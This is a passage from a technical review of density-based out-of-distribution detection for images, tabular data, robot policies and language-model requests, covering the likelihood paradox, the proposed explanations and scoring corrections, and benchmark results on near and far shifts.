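Here H contains the second derivatives of log p at x₀, each Σ is a covariance matrix, and Tr adds up the diagonal entries. For the standard Gaussian, H is minus the identity matrix, and the formula gives exactly ½ × 1000 × (1 − 0.25) = 375. For the Glow with a constant volume term, the sign depends only on the pixel variances. Their sums over pixels are 61.9, 59.2 and 68.1 in the three color channels of CIFAR-10, and 49.6, 52.7 and 53.6 in those of SVHN. Because SVHN has lower variance in every channel, the formula predicts a higher density for its images whatever weights the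 model learns. It also correctly predicts that moving all pixels toward mid-gray raises an image's density.

The approximation is crude because it holds only near the mean, and real images can lie far from it. The two datasets' means also differ by up to 38 on the 0–255 pixel scale. In addition, the derivation treats pixels as uncorrelated, although neighboring pixels in photos are strongly correlated.

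### Smooth images are easy to predict

The very high density of the gray image suggests that the models assign higher density to simpler images in general. In *Deep Networks Favor Simple Data*, Lu, Hao and Chen (2026) ranked CIFAR-10 test images by density and compared the ranking with how well each image compresses as a JPEG. The rank correlation, which is 1 for identical orders, was 0.90 for PixelCNN++, 0.76 for a diffusion model and 0.73 for iGPT, an autoregressive transformer. The models therefore rate simpler images as more likely even within familiar data.

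The ranking also depends little on the training set. Lu and colleagues retrained Glow on a single complex image, the one the original model had rated least likely, and the new ranking of the test images still had a correlation of 0.84 to 0.89 with the original. One network, DINOv2, didn't share the ranking, which they attribute to its training on much larger images. They don't claim to have a final explanation for the pattern.

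*Why Normalizing Flows Fail to Detect Out-of-Distribution Data* (Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson, 2020) finds a mechanism for flows in the *coupling layers* from which Glow and similar models are built. Such a layer can divide the pixels like a checkerboard and predict the black squares from the white ones. It subtracts the prediction and multiplies the remaining error by a scale. A larger scale raises the volume term, but the Gaussian term falls as the scaled error grows, so a large scale raises the likelihood only where the error is small. For an error e, the best scale is 1/|e|, so halving the error adds one bit per predicted pixel value. The likelihood gap between house numbers and CIFAR-10 photos is about what halving the typical error everywhere would produce.

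Predicting a pixel from its neighbors works on any picture with large even areas, even if training included nothing similar. When Kirichenko and colleagues limited this shortcut by narrowing the prediction network, a flow trained on clothing correctly gave digits a lower density. The same change helped a flow trained on faces, but that flow still gave house numbers a slightly higher density than faces. The flows have the capacity to tell the datasets apart, since they could do so when training explicitly pushed down the density of the other dataset.

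Coupling layers can't fully explain the failure, because PixelCNN, VAEs and diffusion models don't have them and fail too. The broader point about predictability extends most easily to PixelCNN, which only predicts pixels from other pixels.

### Low entropy or a bad fit?

Caterini and Loaiza-Ganem (2021), in *Entropic Issues in Likelihood-Based OOD Detection*, explain the failure with a standard identity. For data from any distribution Q,

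average log p(x) = −KL(Q ‖ p) − H(Q)

The *KL divergence* measures how badly the model p matches Q and is zero only for a perfect match. The *entropy* H(Q) measures how unpredictable the data are. The mismatch lowers the average log-likelihood of unfamiliar data, but if the data are simple enough, their low entropy raises it by more. In the Gaussian example, the mismatch lowers it by 318 nats and the lower entropy raises it by 693, which leaves the advantage of 375 nats.

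Caterini and Loaiza-Ganem didn't measure the two terms for images, since entropy is hard to estimate in so many dimensions, but the figures from Nalisnick and colleagues allow a rough check. A Glow model trained on house numbers scores 2.057 bits per dimension on new house numbers, 0.33 fewer than the CIFAR-10 model. If each model fits its own dataset about equally well, the lower entropy of house numbers reduces their score under the CIFAR-10 model by about 1.41 bits per dimension, while the mismatch raises it by only 0.33.

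An experiment in *Mitigating the Likelihood Paradox in Flow-based OOD Detection* (Kim, 2026) fits this account but is hard to interpret. Kim distorted inputs more strongly the less they resembled stored familiar examples. This raised the entropy of unfamiliar data, and the flow then rated it as less likely than familiar data. The flow also produced the correct order when it received only noise in place of the image, so in that case the information about novelty must have come from the comparison with the stored examples.

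Zhang and colleagues attribute this failure to errors in the model's density estimate. They consider it reasonable to assume that the true CIFAR-10 distribution would never produce an image of a house number, so a perfect model would give such images zero density and detect every one. In their worked example, there are a million equally likely familiar images and 10,000 unfamiliar ones, and the model wrongly gives the unfamiliar group 1% of the probability. Each unfamiliar image then has a probability of 0.000001, slightly more than the 0.00000099 of each familiar one. The average log probability of familiar images drops by only 0.01, from −13.8155 to −13.8255, so ordinary training puts very little pressure on the model to remove the error. With only 100 unfamiliar images, an error of 0.01% is enough to make them more likely than the familiar ones.

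Kamkari and colleagues object that poor fit can't explain this, because the models also rate unfamiliar images above images they generated themselves. That result shows that a distribution can fail as a detector for its own samples, as the Gaussian does, but not that the true distribution of CIFAR-10 photos would fail. Their own explanation also involves misplaced density, and it adds a reason why simple data benefit. Images that vary in fewer independent ways fill less volume, so a tiny amount of probability can give them a high density. Suppose familiar data spread over a flat sheet of width 1 and unfamiliar data along a line of length 1, and both are blurred by 0.0001. Even if the model gives the line only a thousandth of the probability, the line is about ten times denser than the sheet.

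The explanations differ mainly on whether the true distribution of the training data gives house numbers any density. The typical-set explanation and the claim that entropy could defeat even a perfect model both require that it does, while Zhang and colleagues assume that it does not. Nobody can test that assumption with a finite sample of photos. Caterini and Loaiza-Ganem concede that without any overlap a perfect model would have an infinite KL divergence on house numbers, so model fit may be part of the problem. The accounts are largely compatible about the trained models. Simple images get high density but almost no total probability, and the models' preference for predictable pixels helps explain why they get that density. On this evidence, misplaced density is the most plausible explanation for a pair as different as CIFAR-10 and SVHN, although correcting it would barely change the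 usual measures of fit.

### Density depends on the units

Le Lan and Dinh (2020), in *Perfect Density Models Cannot Guarantee Anomaly Detection*, argue that even a perfect model can rate unfamiliar data as more likely than its training data, because density depends on how the data is represented. Suppose half of the altitude readings in the lander's training data are spread evenly over the lowest meter and the other half over the next ten meters. The density is 0.5 per meter near the ground and 0.05 higher up. If a new altimeter divides the lowest meter into 100 units and counts each meter above it as one unit, the density becomes 0.005 per unit near the ground and stays at 0.05 higher up. The density is now greater at the higher altitudes, although the flights are the same and each reading carries the same information.

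In general, an invertible change of representation f divides the density by the amount of local stretching:

p_new(f(x)) = p(x) / |det ∂f/∂x|

Le Lan and Dinh prove that a suitable invertible change of variables can give the data points almost any chosen densities, including the same density everywhere. In two or more dimensions, such a change can even swap the densities of a normal point and an anomaly while leaving the overall distribution unchanged. Typicality tests don't solve this problem because they also rely on density.

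Zhang and colleagues reply that no change of representation can raise a density of zero, so anomalies that the true distribution excludes always rank lowest. Le Lan and Dinh correctly answer that adding even slight Gaussian noise to the photos makes every density positive. But the density of a house-number image under the distribution of slightly noisy CIFAR-10 photos could be so small that only an extreme change of representation would rank it above the photos.

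Le Lan and Dinh's proof rules out a guarantee that density-based detection works for every representation of the data, so anyone who uses density has to justify their choice of representation. The proof explains the observed failures less well. It doesn't predict that simple images should get higher likelihoods, and Le Lan and Dinh acknowledge that the argument doesn't apply directly to discrete data. Nalisnick and colleagues' PixelCNN assigned probabilities to discrete pixel values and still rated unfamiliar images as more likely than its training data.

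### Better results outside pixel space

The choice of representation does affect detection in practice. Kirichenko and colleagues also trained flows on embeddings from an ImageNet classifier. The flow trained on CIFAR-10 embeddings detected house numbers with an AUROC of 0.73, and flows trained on embeddings of faces or house numbers detected the other datasets almost perfectly. Each embedding had 1,792 numbers, more than half as many as the image's pixel values, so a lower dimension alone can't explain the improvement.

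Evidence is mixed on whether a better density model of embeddings makes a better detector. *Probability Density from Latent Diffusion Models for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2025) reports that it usually did, although a simple Gaussian beat the diffusion model on one dataset, ImageNet-200. Li and colleagues found the opposite when they modeled each class with a Gaussian. Detection steadily improved as they replaced the fitted covariance with a cruder one. Their one-dimensional example shows how this can happen. Familiar data come from a Gaussian centered on 0 and unfamiliar data from one centered on 2, both with variance 1. The perfect model of the familiar data gives an AUROC of about 0.86. A wrong model centered on −2 gives 0.92 because its center happens to be shifted away from the unfamiliar data.

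Kim, Phee and Yoon (2026) report in *Why Does Counterintuitive Likelihood Behavior Rarely Emerge in Tabular Anomaly Detection?* that the failure is also rare in tabular data. Across 47 datasets, a simple flow had an average AUROC of 0.86, the best of 14 methods. They count a failure only if most other detectors beat the flow by a clear margin. This excludes one dataset where the flow's AUROC was below 0.5, because most other detectors also did no better than chance on it. They attribute the flow's good results to tabular data having fewer dimensions and weaker correlations between features than images.

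Low dimension alone doesn't prevent this problem, however. With only eight dimensions, as in the lander's observations, a standard Gaussian would rate a sample with variance 0.25 as more likely than a training sample about 97% of the time, an AUROC of 0.03. The location of the anomalies matters at least as much as the dimension. A density model of the lander's readings could easily flag a craft tumbling at high speed, because those readings are extreme. But if all the sensors failed and reported their training averages, a Gaussian density model would rate that observation as more likely than any other.

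## Can density-based scores be corrected?

A density model that ranks unfamiliar images wrongly may still hold the information needed to detect them. Several corrections keep the trained model and change how the detector uses its output. The best raise the AUROC for detecting house numbers with a model trained on CIFAR-10 from below 0.1 to above 0.9. They help much less with CIFAR-100, whose photos closely resemble those in CIFAR-10.

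### Subtracting a background model

Most pixels in FashionMNIST's clothing images are black background. *Likelihood Ratios for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Ren, Liu and colleagues, 2019) found a correlation of 0.85 between the share of black pixels in an image and its log-likelihood under a model trained on the dataset. Images of handwritten digits have even more black pixels, which helps explain why the model rates them as more likely than clothing.

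The remedy uses two models with the same design. One learns from the training data. The other, the *background model*, learns from a corrupted copy in which a random 10–20% of the pixels have new values. This destroys the shapes of objects but preserves overall statistics such as the amount of black. The novelty score is

log p_background(x) − log p(x)

If background and content are independent, each log-likelihood is the sum of a background part and a content part. If both models also predict the background equally well, subtracting one log-likelihood from the other cancels the background parts. With PixelCNN++, this subtraction raised the AUROC from 0.089 to 0.994 for digits and from 0.095 to 0.931 for house numbers.

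Ren and colleagues designed the method for identifying bacteria from DNA fragments. By the estimates they cite, 60–80% of genomic sequences belong to unidentified bacteria, so a classifier will often meet unfamiliar ones. They built a dataset of fragments 250 letters long and split it by date of discovery. They treated ten classes known before 2011 as familiar, used 60 classes discovered by 2016 to choose settings, and tested on 60 discovered later. The raw likelihood depended heavily on how many of a fragment's letters were G or C, and its AUROC was 0.626. The likelihood ratio reached 0.755, the best of the methods they compared, but it still misranked about one in four pairs of familiar and unfamiliar fragments.

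The gains don't carry over to every kind of model. In *Density of States Estimation for Out-of-Distribution Detection*, Morningstar, Ham and colleagues (2020) applied the likelihood ratio to Glow with a corruption rate of 15%. The AUROC for house numbers stayed at 0.064. On all eight unfamiliar datasets tested with the CIFAR-10 model, the ratio's AUROC was within about 0.001 of the raw likelihood's, so the subtraction hardly changed the ranking. They suspect that the method works better with autoregressive models, which have a separate likelihood term for each pixel.

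### Subtracting a compressor's code length

A lossless image compressor such as PNG can replace the background model and needs no training. Serrà, Álvarez and colleagues (2019), in *Input complexity and out-of-distribution detection with likelihood-based generative models*, define the novelty score as

S(x) = −log₂ p(x) − L(x)

where L(x) is the compressed size and both terms are in bits per dimension. A code of n bits corresponds to a probability of 2⁻ⁿ, so S is also a likelihood ratio. It compares the trained model with a general-purpose one.

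The table below combines rounded averages for the CIFAR-10 Glow with invented compressed sizes:

| Image | Model's bits | Compressor's bits | S |
|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar photo | 3.5 | 4.6 | −1.1 |
| House number | 2.4 | 2.9 | −0.5 |
| Uniform gray | 0.6 | 0.1 | 0.5 |

The model's bit count alone ranks the gray image as most familiar and the familiar photo as least. Subtracting the compressed size reverses the order. The model needs 1.1 fewer bits per value than the compressor for a familiar photo and 0.5 fewer for a house number, but it needs more bits than the compressor for plain gray.

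The correction therefore depends on the model's advantage over the compressor being largest on familiar data. With Glow and the modern compressor FLIF, Serrà and colleagues raised the AUROC for house numbers from 0.083 to 0.950, and for CIFAR-100 from 0.582 to 0.736. Overfitting probably explains part of the 0.736, because they compared unfamiliar images with the photos used in training, and even CIFAR-10's own test photos had an AUROC of 0.618 against those. With PixelCNN++, the AUROC for CIFAR-100 was only 0.535.

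The choice of compressor can determine whether the correction works. For a Glow model trained on clothing and tested on digits, the AUROC was 0.997 with FLIF, 0.841 with PNG and 0.493 with JPEG2000. The correction can also ruin a score that works. *SCOPED* (Barkley, Culbertson and Fridovich-Keil, 2025) reproduces results for diffusion models with house numbers as the familiar data and CIFAR-10 photos as the unfamiliar data. The complexity correction lowered the AUROC from 0.990 for the raw likelihood to 0.080. Photos are harder to compress than house numbers, so subtracting the compressed size made the photos look familiar.

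### Testing for typicality

The test in *Detecting Out-of-Distribution Inputs to Deep Generative Models Using Typicality* treats inputs as suspicious if they are either too unlikely or too likely. For a batch of M inputs, the novelty score is

| (1/M) · Σ −log p(xₘ) − H |

where H is the model's entropy, the average of −log p(x) over the model's own samples. In practice, averaging over the training data instead gave better detection. To set the threshold, the researchers drew many batches of size M from a calibration set and chose the value that 99% of their scores stayed below.

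This test can catch a lander whose sensors have all failed and report their training averages. Suppose the eight readings normally follow a standard Gaussian. For familiar observations, −log p(x) is on average 4 nats above its minimum, with a standard deviation of 2. The failed sensors produce the minimum, which is 4 nats from that average, so their score is 4. A threshold just below 4 would catch them but also flag about 4% of familiar observations. Averaging over ten independent observations reduces the standard deviation to 0.63, so the same gap becomes more than six standard deviations. But consecutive readings from a lander are not independent, so the real gain would be smaller.

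With a Glow model trained on CIFAR-10, the test flagged 42% of batches of two house-number images and every batch of ten, at a false alarm rate of 1%. It caught only about 20% of CIFAR-100 batches, even with 150 images per batch. It failed completely for a Glow model trained on celebrity faces and tested on CIFAR-10. The CIFAR-10 photos' average log-likelihood was closer to the training average than the new faces' average was, so larger batches could not help.

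### Combining several statistics

The log-likelihood a flow assigns to an input is the sum of a Gaussian term and a volume term, so two inputs can have the same log-likelihood even when their terms differ. If the two terms are −100 and 40 for a familiar image and −120 and 60 for an unfamiliar one, both log-likelihoods are −60, and no test based only on the sum can tell the images apart.

*Density of states estimation* (DoSE), the method that Morningstar and colleagues propose, looks at several such statistics T₁, T₂, … at once. It estimates how each statistic is distributed over the training data and adds up how unusual the new values are:

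novelty score = −log q₁(T₁(x)) − log q₂(T₂(x)) − …

The name "density of states" comes from physics, where it describes how many configurations of a system share a given value, such as an energy. For Glow, the statistics are the Gaussian term, the volume term and their sum, the full log-likelihood. Adding the logarithms treats these statistics as independent, but the log-likelihood depends on the other two. A second version avoids this assumption by fitting a boundary around all the statistics jointly.

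Morningstar and colleagues compared the methods on the same Glow models, scoring one image at a time. These are the AUROCs:

| Familiar data | Unfamiliar data | Raw likelihood | Likelihood ratio | Typicality | DoSE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | House numbers | 0.064 | 0.064 | 0.870 | 0.973 |
| Faces | CIFAR-10 | 0.404 | 0.323 | 0.634 | 0.861 |
| House numbers | CIFAR-10 | 0.990 | 0.819 | 0.970 | 0.988 |
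| CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | 0.520 | 0.520 | 0.548 | 0.569 |
| CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-10 upside down | 0.505 | 0.505 | 0.501 | 0.533 |

DoSE does best where the raw likelihood fails, and is otherwise almost as accurate as the raw likelihood. The last two rows show its limit. A photo and its upside-down copy contain the same colors and textures, so the three statistics are almost equally typical for both. The face model, by contrast, detected mirrored faces with an AUROC of 0.945, although an alarm for a mirrored face would be useful in few applications.

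### Measuring local dimension

Kamkari and colleagues explain the high density of simple images by how little volume they fill, and their correction measures this directly. The *local intrinsic dimension*, or LID, is the number of independent directions in which the data vary around a point. It is 2 on a flat sheet and 1 on a line. In a three-dimensional example, the data have width σ in those directions and a much smaller width ε in the others. The volume around a point is then proportional to

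ε³ · (σ/ε)^LID

Each lost dimension divides the volume by σ/ε, which was 10,000 in the earlier example of the sheet and the line. High density with a low LID therefore suggests that the region around an input contains very little probability mass, so the detector accepts the input as familiar only if both density and LID are high.

The usual ways of estimating this dimension need samples near the input, but the model almost never generates any near an unfamiliar input. An existing estimator avoids this problem by using a diffusion model. It adds a little noise to the input several times and computes the direction in which each noisy copy's likelihood increases fastest. These directions point back toward the sheet or line. The number of independent directions among them is the number of dimensions in which the data do not vary, and subtracting it from the total number of dimensions gives the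 LID.

Kamkari and colleagues report that their method matches or beats the best earlier detectors built on the same flows and diffusion models. It would miss unfamiliar images that have high density and vary in as many ways as the training data. They argue that such images can't exist, because the model would then generate them. This argument is convincing for house numbers but less so for near shifts, since a CIFAR-10 model might well generate images that could pass for CIFAR-100 photos.

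### Diffusion scores and robot data

A diffusion model learns the gradient of the log density of noisy data, and *SCOPED* uses this gradient to test typicality without computing a likelihood. It compares the gradient's squared length with the curvature of the log density:

T(x) = ‖∇ log p(x)‖² / (−Tr ∇² log p(x))

The numerator and denominator of T(x) have the same average for data from p. For a standard Gaussian in 1,000 dimensions, T(x) is ‖x‖²/1000, which is close to 1 for samples and about 0.25 for data with a variance of 0.25. It is also about 1 for the point (31.6, 0, …, 0), so T can miss the same anomalies as a typicality test. Because the usual value of T varies between datasets, Barkley and colleagues estimate its distribution h on familiar data and use −log h(T(x)) as the novelty score.

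Each evaluation takes one pass through the network for the gradient and one calculation of similar cost to estimate the curvature. For images, SCOPED uses two noise levels, so it needs the equivalent of about four passes:

| Method | Network passes per image | Average AUROC over nine dataset pairs |
|---|---|---|
| SCOPED | about 4 | 0.892 |
| DiffPath | 10 | 0.918 |
| MSMA | 10 | 0.928 |
| Repairing masked images (LMD) | 10,000 | 0.868 |
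| Raw diffusion likelihood | 1,000 | 0.652 |

The order-of-magnitude reduction in passes that Barkley and colleagues describe holds only against the methods that need the most passes. DiffPath and MSMA need only two and a half times as many passes as SCOPED and are more accurate. SCOPED can run its evaluations in parallel, though, while DiffPath has to run its steps in sequence. On CIFAR-100, SCOPED's AUROC was 0.477, slightly worse than guessing.

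Unlike most work on density models, the study also tests data from robot control. Each data point consists of an observation, the action taken, the next observation and the reward. In the DeepMind Control Suite, a set of simulated robots, the detector learned from the data of a humanoid trained to stand and scored data from one trained to walk. The AUROC was 1.000 in this and nine other comparisons. The reward alone might separate some of these tasks, and a deployed robot may not receive a reward. In four of the comparisons, the two policies had learned the same task and differed only in their random training seed. Both were proficient, so an alarm in these cases would not be evidence of incompetence.

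On D4RL, a collection of recordings from policies of different skill, detection was nearly perfect for most pairs of datasets from a simulated hopper and walker. It was harder for a four-legged "ant", especially when the detector had to distinguish a partly trained policy from an expert. Training the detector on the most varied recordings, which include a policy's early exploration, usually made detection worse. Barkley and colleagues think these noisy attempts blur the boundary between the datasets. They present the robot tests as sanity checks and do not compare SCOPED with simpler detectors, so whether it works better than those detectors for policies is still unknown.

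### Typicality for language models

*Trust The Typical* (Ganguly, Sankar and colleagues, 2026) applies typicality to requests sent to language models. Its detector learns what safe requests look like and flags anything unusual, without training on harmful examples. Three separate networks each turn a request into an embedding, and four measures per network describe how the request lies among its neighbors in a collection of about 40,000 safe ones. The detector models the distribution of these twelve numbers on safe requests, much as DoSE does with its statistics, and does not use the language model's likelihood.

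On OffensEval, a set of offensive texts, one version of the detector had an AUROC of 0.994 and an FPR95 of 2%. These results may overstate how well it recognizes harm. OffensEval consists of tweets, while the safe examples are instructions to an assistant, so the detector could succeed partly by telling tweets from instructions. Harmful requests can also be phrased in ordinary language, and on XSTest, which contains harmful and harmless requests with similar wording, the AUROC was 0.580 and the FPR95 was 88%.

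### Every correction contains a guess

Li and colleagues object that no model of the familiar data can determine whether an input is unfamiliar. By Bayes' rule, the odds that x is unfamiliar are proportional to

p(x | unfamiliar) / p(x | familiar)

A density model of the familiar data supplies only the denominator of the ratio between the unfamiliar and familiar densities. In the earlier example of two Gaussians, centered on 0 for familiar data and on 2 for unfamiliar data, the logarithm of this ratio is 2x − 2, so the largest values of x are the most suspicious. If the unfamiliar data are centered on −2 instead, the logarithm is −2x − 2 and the ranking reverses, even though the familiar data are the same.

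Each correction makes an assumption about the numerator, explicitly or implicitly. The likelihood ratio assumes that unfamiliar data resemble corrupted training data, and the complexity correction assumes that they are easy to compress. Even a technical detail can contain such an assumption, as when SCOPED multiplies T by the sign of the sum of the gradient's components. In one test, removing this factor raised the AUROC for CIFAR-10 against CIFAR-100 from 0.468 to 0.863, but lowered it for faces against CIFAR-10 from 0.924 to 0.602. Familiar data alone provide no basis for choosing between the two versions.

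Using the raw density also amounts to guessing, in this case that unfamiliar inputs are spread evenly over all possible values, so the need to guess is not a reason to go back to it. A guess can also be useful without being exact. Ren and colleagues chose their settings for detecting house numbers using grayscale CIFAR-10 photos, and their settings for detecting new bacteria using classes discovered earlier. An engineer could likewise simulate failed sensors and weak engines for the lander and use these runs to model the numerator.

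Li and colleagues reply that in areas such as autonomous driving, unfamiliar situations are different each time. A guess is therefore most useful where new cases resemble earlier ones or where engineers can list the likely faults. Bacteria are such a case, but detection still tended to be worse for new classes genetically close to the familiar ones.

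## Which shifts are hard to detect, and which should raise an alarm?

The corrected density scores detect house numbers well but barely distinguish CIFAR-100 from CIFAR-10. Scores from classifiers have the same weakness. In *Exploring the Limits of Out-of-Distribution Detection*, Fort, Ren and Lakshminarayanan (2021) report that the best detectors for networks trained on CIFAR-100 had an AUROC of almost 0.99 on house numbers but only about 0.85 on CIFAR-10. House numbers are the standard far shift from CIFAR-100, and CIFAR-10 is the standard near shift. The two CIFAR sets share no classes, but both consist of small photos of things like animals and vehicles.

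### Why no agreed distance separates near from far

A pencil sketch of a dog differs more from dog photos at the pixel level than a photo of a wolf does, but only the wolf needs a new label. Which image is closer to the dog photos depends on which features matter for the task. Distances between embeddings can't reliably answer this, because they depend on what the network learned. A network trained on airplanes, cats and trucks, for example, gave dogs almost the same embeddings as cats.

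Benchmarks distinguish near shifts from far shifts in different ways. *OpenOOD* (2022), a standard collection of datasets and detectors, defines near shifts as purely semantic and far shifts as semantic with an obvious covariate shift added. Its successor, *OpenOOD v1.5* (Zhang, Yang and colleagues, 2023), groups the unfamiliar datasets for CIFAR by content. ImageNet's 1,000 classes are too varied for that, so it groups those datasets by how well existing detectors do, which makes near shifts on ImageNet hard to detect by definition. On CIFAR-100, by contrast, the maximum softmax probability had an AUROC of 0.803 on the near group and 0.778 on the far group, so the far images were slightly harder to detect.

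Zhang and colleagues also formally define out-of-distribution data. Their definition requires almost all of the unfamiliar distribution to lie where the familiar one has practically no probability. This is a yes-or-no condition, so it can't rank one shift as nearer than another.

### Measuring closeness by confusion

Winkens, Bunel and colleagues (2020), in *Contrastive Training for Improved Out-of-Distribution Detection*, proposed measuring how easily a classifier confuses the two datasets. They train five classifiers on both datasets together, with labels for all the classes. They then show these classifiers new photos from the unfamiliar dataset and add up the probability that each photo receives for the familiar classes. The *confusion log probability*, or CLP, is the logarithm of the average:

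CLP = log(average probability given to familiar classes)

If three leopard photos receive 0.30, 0.10 and 0.05 for the CIFAR-10 classes, the average is 0.15 and the CLP is about −1.9. The measured value for leopards was −1.93, and for oak trees it was −5.34. CIFAR-10 has cats and dogs, which resemble leopards, but nothing like an oak tree. A single unfamiliar dataset can therefore contain both near and far classes, as the ranges across classes show:

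| Familiar data | Unfamiliar data | CLP of the classes | AUROC, maximum softmax probability | AUROC, Winkens and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100 | CIFAR-10 | −4.5 to −2.6 | 0.771 | 0.783 |
| CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | −7.4 to −0.8 | 0.864 | 0.929 |
| CIFAR-10 | House numbers | −12.1 to −7.6 | 0.899 | 0.995 |

The measure is not symmetric, so swapping the familiar and unfamiliar datasets changes its value. It also depends on the classifiers, since better ones would confuse the same photos less. Its main limitation is that it needs labeled examples of the unfamiliar data. Researchers can therefore use it to describe a test set, but it won't tell an engineer how close the next unexpected input will be to the familiar data.

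The detector in the last column uses *contrastive training*, in which the network learns to give two altered copies of one photo similar embeddings and to push different photos apart, even photos of the same class. The network therefore tends to keep distinctions that the class labels don't require. Contrastive training helped most with near classes, but some errors remained. The detector scored one photo of a pickup truck as more familiar than nearly all of the CIFAR-10 test photos. CIFAR-10 includes trucks and automobiles, so it is debatable whether a pickup truck should have raised an alarm.

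### What large pretrained models changed

Fort and colleagues took a vision transformer pretrained on ImageNet-21k, which has about 21,000 classes, and trained it further on CIFAR-100. They detected CIFAR-10 images with an AUROC of 0.96 using the Mahalanobis distance between the network's embeddings, compared with the previous best of 0.85. Even the maximum softmax probability reached 0.92, so most of the improvement came from the network rather than the score. The researchers also tried the task themselves and reached about 0.96. The task was easier for them because they had to remember only the ten CIFAR-10 classes, and they don't present their result as the limit of human ability.

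However, ImageNet-21k contains dogs, cars and other objects that also appear in CIFAR-10. The first stage of training therefore included many of the objects that were later treated as unfamiliar, and only the second stage excluded them. The result shows that broad training produces features that separate similar classes, but it is weaker evidence about objects that are missing from the broad training as well.

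With one labeled image per unfamiliar class, the AUROC rose further, to 0.987, and with ten it reached 0.995. An engineer who can collect a few examples of the unfamiliar inputs a policy is likely to meet may gain more from them than from a better scoring method.

The architecture alone doesn't explain the improvement. Zhang and colleagues found no clear advantage for transformers over older convolutional networks when both were trained only on the standard ImageNet. But DINOv2, a large network trained on images without labels, did consistently better than an ordinary classifier after they added a single trained layer to it. *Equipping Vision Foundation Model with Mixture of Experts for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2025) reports that DINOv2's features give strong detection without further training, and that further training on the familiar data doesn't always help.

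### Where near and far results stand

On ImageNet, newer scores have improved far detection much more than near detection. These are AUROCs from *OpenOOD v1.5* for one convolutional network, averaged over the datasets in each group:

| Score | Near | Far |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum softmax probability | 0.760 | 0.852 |
| Energy | 0.759 | 0.895 |
| Nearest neighbor | 0.711 | 0.902 |
| ASH | 0.782 | 0.957 |

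ASH prunes and adjusts the network's internal activations before computing a score. It improved AUROC over the 2016 baseline by 0.105 on far shifts but by 0.022 on near ones. Training the network on randomly distorted images raised ASH's near-shift AUROC to 0.822, the best in the comparison. But no score was best on every benchmark. On CIFAR-10, ASH's near-shift AUROC was 0.753, below the baseline's 0.880.

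More recent scores have also improved near detection, but still by less than far detection. In Pasarkar and Dieng's comparison, averaged over three ImageNet networks, the Vendi Novelty Score reached 0.807 on near shifts, compared with 0.754 for the maximum softmax probability, and 0.937 on far shifts, compared with 0.859.

The strongest results now come from large pretrained networks. *Scaling Pretrained Representations Enables Label-Free Out-of-Distribution Detection Without Fine-Tuning* (2026) applies the Mahalanobis distance to DINOv3 embeddings without using class labels. Across nine standard dataset pairs, the average AUROC rose from 0.984 with the small version of the network to 0.994 with the large one. On the hardest pair it rose from 0.864 to 0.970, but on one easy pair it fell from 0.997 to 0.983. The method could suit policies, which have no class labels, although these tests used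 only images.

Near out-of-distribution detection remains difficult when the unfamiliar images come from the same collection as the familiar ones. *Fi-ImageNet-1k* (2026) uses 655 unfamiliar images found in ImageNet's validation set. For a dozen networks trained only on ImageNet, the best detection score for each network reached an AUROC of only 0.725 to 0.777. Two common definitions disagree about these images, which are out-of-distribution if the term refers to content but not if it refers to source.

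### What the semantic–covariate distinction fails to sort

A covariate shift changes how often different inputs x occur, but not the probability of each label y given the input, p(y | x). For a classifier of dogs and vehicles, a blurred photo of a dog is an example of covariate shift, and a photo of a chair, which is neither, is an example of semantic shift.

Yang, Zhang and Russakovsky (2023), in *ImageNet-OOD*, point out that a classifier trained on dogs and vehicles may in effect have learned to tell animals from vehicles. If so, a photo of a cat belongs to a new class according to the labels, but is an unusual example of a known class according to the rule the network learned. The training data alone don't determine which description is right.

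Many shifts combine new classes with a change in style. House numbers differ from CIFAR-10 photos in content, and also in color, texture and framing. *COOkeD* (2025) notes that such differences make far datasets easier to detect. A detector could therefore score well on a test of new classes by reacting mainly to the change in style.

### What remains when the style stays the same

Yang and colleagues built a dataset to test for this. ImageNet's 1,000 classes belong to the larger ImageNet-21K, so classes from the rest of that collection come with photos gathered in the same way. The researchers then removed ambiguous classes:

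- **Broader and narrower terms.** "Frozen dessert" overlaps with the familiar class "ice cream".
- **All living things.** "Herbivore" contains photos of cattle, but the collection's hierarchy doesn't record that connection.
- **Classes covered by a more general rule.** This excludes cases like the cat.
- **Classes that look the same.** People can hardly tell a viola from a violin in a photo, and nearly every photo of an aqualung shows a scuba diver, which is a familiar class.

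The last step took 20 hours of manual selection and a six-hour review. It left 31,807 images in 637 classes. Yang and colleagues compared this dataset with OpenImage-O, whose unfamiliar images come from another source. The last column of the table uses sketches of familiar objects as the familiar data and ImageNet-OOD as the unfamiliar data. All figures are AUROCs averaged over 13 networks:

| Score | Photos vs. OpenImage-O | Photos vs. ImageNet-OOD | Sketches vs. ImageNet-OOD |
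|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum softmax probability | 0.846 | 0.798 | 0.464 |
| MaxLogit | 0.879 | 0.805 | 0.410 |
| Energy | 0.876 | 0.799 | 0.399 |
| ViM | 0.889 | 0.798 | 0.318 |
| ASH | 0.901 | 0.795 | 0.418 |

ViM combines the logits with a measure of how unusual the embedding is. On OpenImage-O, the newer scores beat the maximum softmax probability by 0.03 to 0.055. On ImageNet-OOD, this advantage shrank to less than 0.01 or disappeared. In the last column, every score did worse than guessing because it tended to rank a sketch of a known object as more unfamiliar than a photo of a new one. This error was more common with the newer scores than with the maximum softmax probability.

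ViM can be sensitive to zoom even when the network's prediction barely changes. In one example, the network recognized a photo of an ostrich with almost complete confidence, and ViM scored the photo as more familiar than 99% of the ImageNet-OOD images. After the researchers zoomed in, the network was still correct and 98% confident, but ViM scored the photo as more familiar than only 61.6% of those images.

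The scores were also computed on networks with random weights. Such a network has learned nothing, so its scores should not rate one kind of image as more familiar than another. Yet blurred images tended to score as unfamiliar and noisy ones as familiar, while the AUROC for ImageNet-OOD stayed close to 0.5, which is chance. The scores therefore partly reflect the image and the network's design rather than the training data.

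The finding covers detectors available by 2023, and later ones may do better. The Vendi Novelty Score beat the baseline by about 0.04 on SSB-hard, whose classes also come from ImageNet-21K. But SSB-hard was not filtered for ambiguous classes in the same way, so it is a less clean test.

### Should a change in appearance raise an alarm?

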